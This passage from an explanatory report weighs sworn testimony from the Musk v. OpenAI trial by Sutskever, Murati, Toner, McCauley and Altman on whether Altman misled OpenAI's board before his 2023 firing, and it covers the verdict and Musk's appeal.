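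A pattern is also less convincing if the same few people identified every instance, because directors who already distrusted Altman would tend to see deceit in ambiguous behaviour. But people outside the board also complained about him. Hao reports that after OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft, some members of Dario Amodei's research team thought Microsoft had received wider access to the technology than Altman had described to them. Amodei and several others later took their doubts about Altman to the board separately. They went on to found Anthropic, so they are not neutral now, but they raised their concerns years before the firing. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who worked for Altman at OpenAI for two years, wrote that Altman was always nice to him but "lied to me on various occasions". Irving's post, as quoted in the *Evaluation*, gives no details.

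Toner had weaker evidence when she extended the pattern to Altman's earlier career. She said the start-up incubator Y Combinator had fired him. Its co-founder Paul Graham denies this and says Y Combinator asked Altman to choose between running it and running OpenAI. Graham had already objected to the word "fired" in the Wall Street Journal five months before the podcast, so Toner could have checked. She also said managers at Loopt, Altman's first company, had twice asked its board to dismiss him for "deceptive and chaotic behavior". That claim comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Journal more than a decade later, and Loopt's board kept him. Neither story affects what Toner saw firsthand at OpenAI, but the mistake about Y Combinator is a reason to be careful with her second-hand claims.

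The day after the podcast came out, Altman said he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with her recollection. On the witness stand in 2026 he said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to MEXC's *Altman denies deception as Musk trial puts OpenAI’s future on the line* (2026). He refused to concede that the board had fired him for lying and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. His denial of any intent to deceive answers the complaints about ChatGPT and the Startup Fund fairly well, because he and OpenAI mostly dispute how much those facts matter. It is a weaker answer on the safety approvals and on what he told Sutskever about McCauley, where he needs to show either that he did not say what the directors allege or that he believed it when he said it.

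## What was said under oath in 2025 and 2026

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning its nonprofit mission, and his case depended partly on whether a jury believed Altman about what the founders had agreed. Musk's lawyers therefore used Altman's firing to argue that OpenAI's own board had not trusted him, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

The main witnesses gave depositions, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before trial, and some also testified in person at the trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Their testimony deserves more weight than a podcast or an anonymous interview, because lying under oath is a crime and lawyers for both sides can ask questions. But Sutskever gave his deposition almost two years after the firing and often answered that he did not remember. Murati and Toner appeared at the trial on video, so the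 jury saw the passages lawyers had picked.

### The Sutskever memo

Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, questioned Sutskever on 1 October 2025. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* quotes the first page of Sutskever's 52-page memo, where he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever confirmed that this had been his view and said he had thought the right response was "termination".

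Sutskever had already described his concerns to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He sent the memo to those three as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he felt that, if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Toner has given much the same reason for the directors' secrecy. Sutskever also wrote a critical memo about Brockman, which his lawyers had kept but not given to Musk's side.

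The memo therefore collected support for a conclusion Sutskever had already reached. He had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, and had been waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He rejected the word "planning" because removing Altman had not seemed feasible until several directors left. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) makes this sound more like a year-long investigation, while Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) says he thought about his concerns for about a year, which fits the deposition better. Either way, he is unlikely to have turned against Altman over something he discovered in November 2023.

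### What Sutskever knew at first hand

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, spent much of her time asking Sutskever how he knew the things he had written in the memo. He said that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati and that he "fully believed" what she told him. The table lists his answers on five of the memo's allegations about Altman.

| Allegation | Where Sutskever got it | Whether he checked it |
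|---|---|---|
| Altman misled Murati about the legal department's view of a safety review | Murati and her screenshots | No; he did not speak to Jason Kwon, the lawyer concerned |
| Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati, repeating a conversation with Lightcap | No; he did not ask Lightcap |
| Altman set Daniela Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, against Murati | Murati | Eddy did not ask |
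| Altman subtly retaliated against Murati for her feedback | Apparently Murati, who supplied screenshots | No; he did not speak to Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between the two |
| Altman told Sutskever and a colleague named Jakub conflicting things | Partly his own experience | Eddy did not ask |

Sutskever had direct knowledge of only the last of these, and perhaps only half of it, since he knew what Altman had told him but may have learned from others what Altman told Jakub. When Eddy asked what the lie had been, Sutskever answered that Altman gave the two men conflicting accounts of how the company would be run. That could be deliberate deceit, or the habit of a manager who avoids arguments by agreeing with whoever is in the room. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes Sutskever and Murati as complaining about Altman's "conflict-averse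 management style". Such a habit is still a failure of candour, because it can leave people badly misinformed, but the example doesn't justify the word "lying" without more detail.

The memo also criticized Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Dario Amodei's demands to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. If that is accurate, it shows indecision more than dishonesty.

Sutskever said it had not occurred to him to speak to the people he named. In his memo, he suggested that the directors might talk to two senior researchers, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether anyone had. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. This is probably what WilmerHale meant when it found that the directors had acted "without a full inquiry". WilmerHale also interviewed Sutskever, so its lawyers very likely knew about the memo, though OpenAI's summary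 does not mention it.

He told Eddy that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". This was a fairly serious admission about his method, given the memo's purpose, but he did not withdraw the accusation. When Eddy asked whether he had learned facts that changed his view, he said no. At the trial on 11 May 2026 he again confirmed what he had written and said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", as Reuters reported. He said he had signed the employees' letter to try to save the company from destruction (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*), which he could have done while still believing everything in his memo.

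Sutskever's financial ties to OpenAI make his criticism of Altman somewhat more credible, because they gave him reasons to protect the company. He told the court that his stake was worth about $7 billion, a figure he had refused to give at his deposition, and that he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. But he now runs a competitor, Safe Superintelligence, and he also had an interest in justifying his vote to remove Altman.

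Some of his testimony helps Altman. Sutskever thought Toner's research paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and said he had at one point supported removing her or asking her to leave. Altman therefore had some support on the board when he tried to push her out, regardless of what he said about McCauley's opinion.

### Murati's account

On 6 May 2026 the jury watched a video of Murati's deposition. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the deployment safety board. She then checked with Kwon, who led the department, and his account did not match Altman's. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, as she understood it, she said no. Citing The New Yorker, *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which is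 also the model in Sutskever's memo.

This is much better evidence than the memo, because Murati took part in both conversations. What Altman told her was probably wrong, but he may not have known that. He could have misunderstood Kwon, or Kwon could have been clearer with Murati than with him. Futurism's *Under Oath* reported that Altman had "incorrectly" told her that the lawyers had cleared the model, which fairly describes what she can prove. Sutskever, who had called it lying, admitted that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to.

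The incident also concerns what Altman told an executive, while the directors' announcement was about what he told the board. It was still relevant to their decision, because directors who heard that he had misinformed his chief technology officer about a safety review had good reason to wonder whether he was giving them reliable information on the same subject. But it would be a mistake to treat this incident, or the other allegations in the table, as examples of Altman misleading the board.

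Murati complained more broadly that Altman kept "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she also accused him of creating chaos, undermining her role and at times deceiving her and others. She said her criticism was entirely about management. Her complaint about contradictory messages closely resembles Sutskever's story about Jakub, but Sutskever got so much of his material from her that the two are not fully independent witnesses.

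She nevertheless wanted Altman to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification, because she believed OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She could have thought that Altman was hard to trust and that firing him so abruptly was worse, so her support for his return is little evidence of whether she thought he was honest.

Murati's own role in the firing is less clear. Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time", whereas she has said that she did not support the removal and only gave directors feedback when they asked. She may have discussed it without wanting it, but if Sutskever is right, she was more involved than her account suggests. According to the subtitle of Field's article, her documents "mostly confuse her own story". Murati now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab, which gives her a possible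 motive to damage Altman. But she also had a reason to present her complaints as ordinary feedback, which would have led her to understate them.

### Toner and McCauley on the pattern

Toner came closest to defining the board's phrase when she testified about a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She said the decision began when Sutskever confided his concerns. The directors could then consider his complaints alongside their own experience of Altman, including the ChatGPT launch and the safety approvals.

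A chief executive can resist oversight without being dishonest, by openly arguing with directors or refusing their requests. He can also mislead a board while appearing to obey it. In the November announcement, the board cited only Altman's lack of candour, which it said had hindered its work. The directors may have thought that he resisted oversight mainly by controlling what they knew, in which case the announcement covered both the dishonesty and the resistance. If they also objected to open resistance, the announcement left out part of their reasoning.

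While questioning Altman, Molo cited stronger language from a former director, apparently McCauley, who had testified that Altman fostered a "toxic culture of lying" (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*). Molo added that seven former OpenAI officials had called Altman untrustworthy. During this cross-examination, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers reminded jurors that "lawyers' questions are not evidence", according to *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (Daily Journal, 2026). The former director's sworn testimony is evidence, but "culture" is a judgement about the whole company, so that remark is less useful for deciding whether Altman misled the board than McCauley's testimony about particular events, such as the ChatGPT launch. The trial also gave her and Toner an opportunity to defend the decision that led to the loss of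 their board seats.

OpenAI's lawyers looked for a different motive. Eddy asked Sutskever about Toner's connections to people at Anthropic, and Sutskever confirmed that on the weekend after the firing the board had talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had approached the other first. He said he had been very unhappy about the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive". By his account the talks happened after the removal and ended very quickly, so they are not evidence that the directors fired Altman in order to merge. They may still reflect badly on the directors' judgement, because a merger would have been a drastic step.

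### Altman's answers

Altman took the stand on 12 May 2026. Molo began by asking whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman said he believed so. According to the Daily Journal, he also said he typically told the truth, though he had told the occasional lie. When Molo asked whether he had misled people in business, Altman replied that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Molo said this was not his question, and Altman answered, "I do not think so."

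Molo named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as people who had testified that Altman lied to them or misled them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree. That is a poor answer to Murati, who had described a particular conversation with him. He answered this way partly because Molo was trying to make him look dishonest, and he had little to gain from debating details on Molo's terms. He also had the most to lose of any witness, since Musk was asking the court to remove him from OpenAI's leadership.

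Even if Altman is right that the firing came from miscommunication and that he never tried to deceive the board, he could still have given the directors incomplete or contradictory information. The disagreement would then be about his intentions, which the directors did not mention in their statement.

Altman told the court that he doubted candour was the full reason for his removal, and added that "they asked me to come back the next morning". He seems to have meant that directors who thought him dishonest would not have wanted him back so soon. But the company was in turmoil by then, and the directors could have explored his return to save it while still distrusting him. By Sunday night they had hired Shear instead.

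Altman doubted only that candour was the board's "full" reason, and there is better evidence for that doubt than the grounds he gave. Toner testified about resistance to oversight as well as honesty, WilmerHale mentioned "internal management challenges", and Sutskever had wanted a new chief executive for a year. This evidence suggests that the directors had concerns besides candour, but not that candour was a pretext.

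Altman testified that he had been angry and hurt, and had agreed to return only if the old board was replaced by a stable one that "would work with me". Someone who already believed he resisted oversight might take that condition as confirmation, but few chief executives would agree to work for directors who had just fired them.

### The verdict and the appeal

Molo returned to Altman's firing in his closing argument. Eddy, representing OpenAI, argued that nobody had shown that Musk attached conditions to his donations. That defence could succeed even if the jurors did not trust Altman.

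On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the time limit for suing, which was three years, according to Fortune (2026). The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" that Musk had waited too long, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports that the verdict form shows that the jurors answered only questions about the time limit.

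The verdict therefore did not decide whether Altman had been candid with his board, although Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury found OpenAI and its two co-founders "not liable". Even if Musk had sued in time, the main question would have been whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Altman's dealings with the 2023 board mattered only as evidence of whether he was credible.

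Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026). He complained that no one had ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders enriched themselves at the charity's expense, so an appeal would be unlikely to settle why the board fired Altman.

The lawsuit has made far more of the evidence public than OpenAI or either board did. Before the trial, the court unsealed thousands of pages, including parts of the depositions of Altman, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. Once the trial began, The Verge (2026) kept a running list of the exhibits released. More evidence could follow, because part of the case is continuing. In July 2026 Musk won an order that could allow the court to consider his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to *Musk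 turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026). But those claims are about competition and fundraising, so Musk's lawyers would have less reason to question witnesses about the firing.
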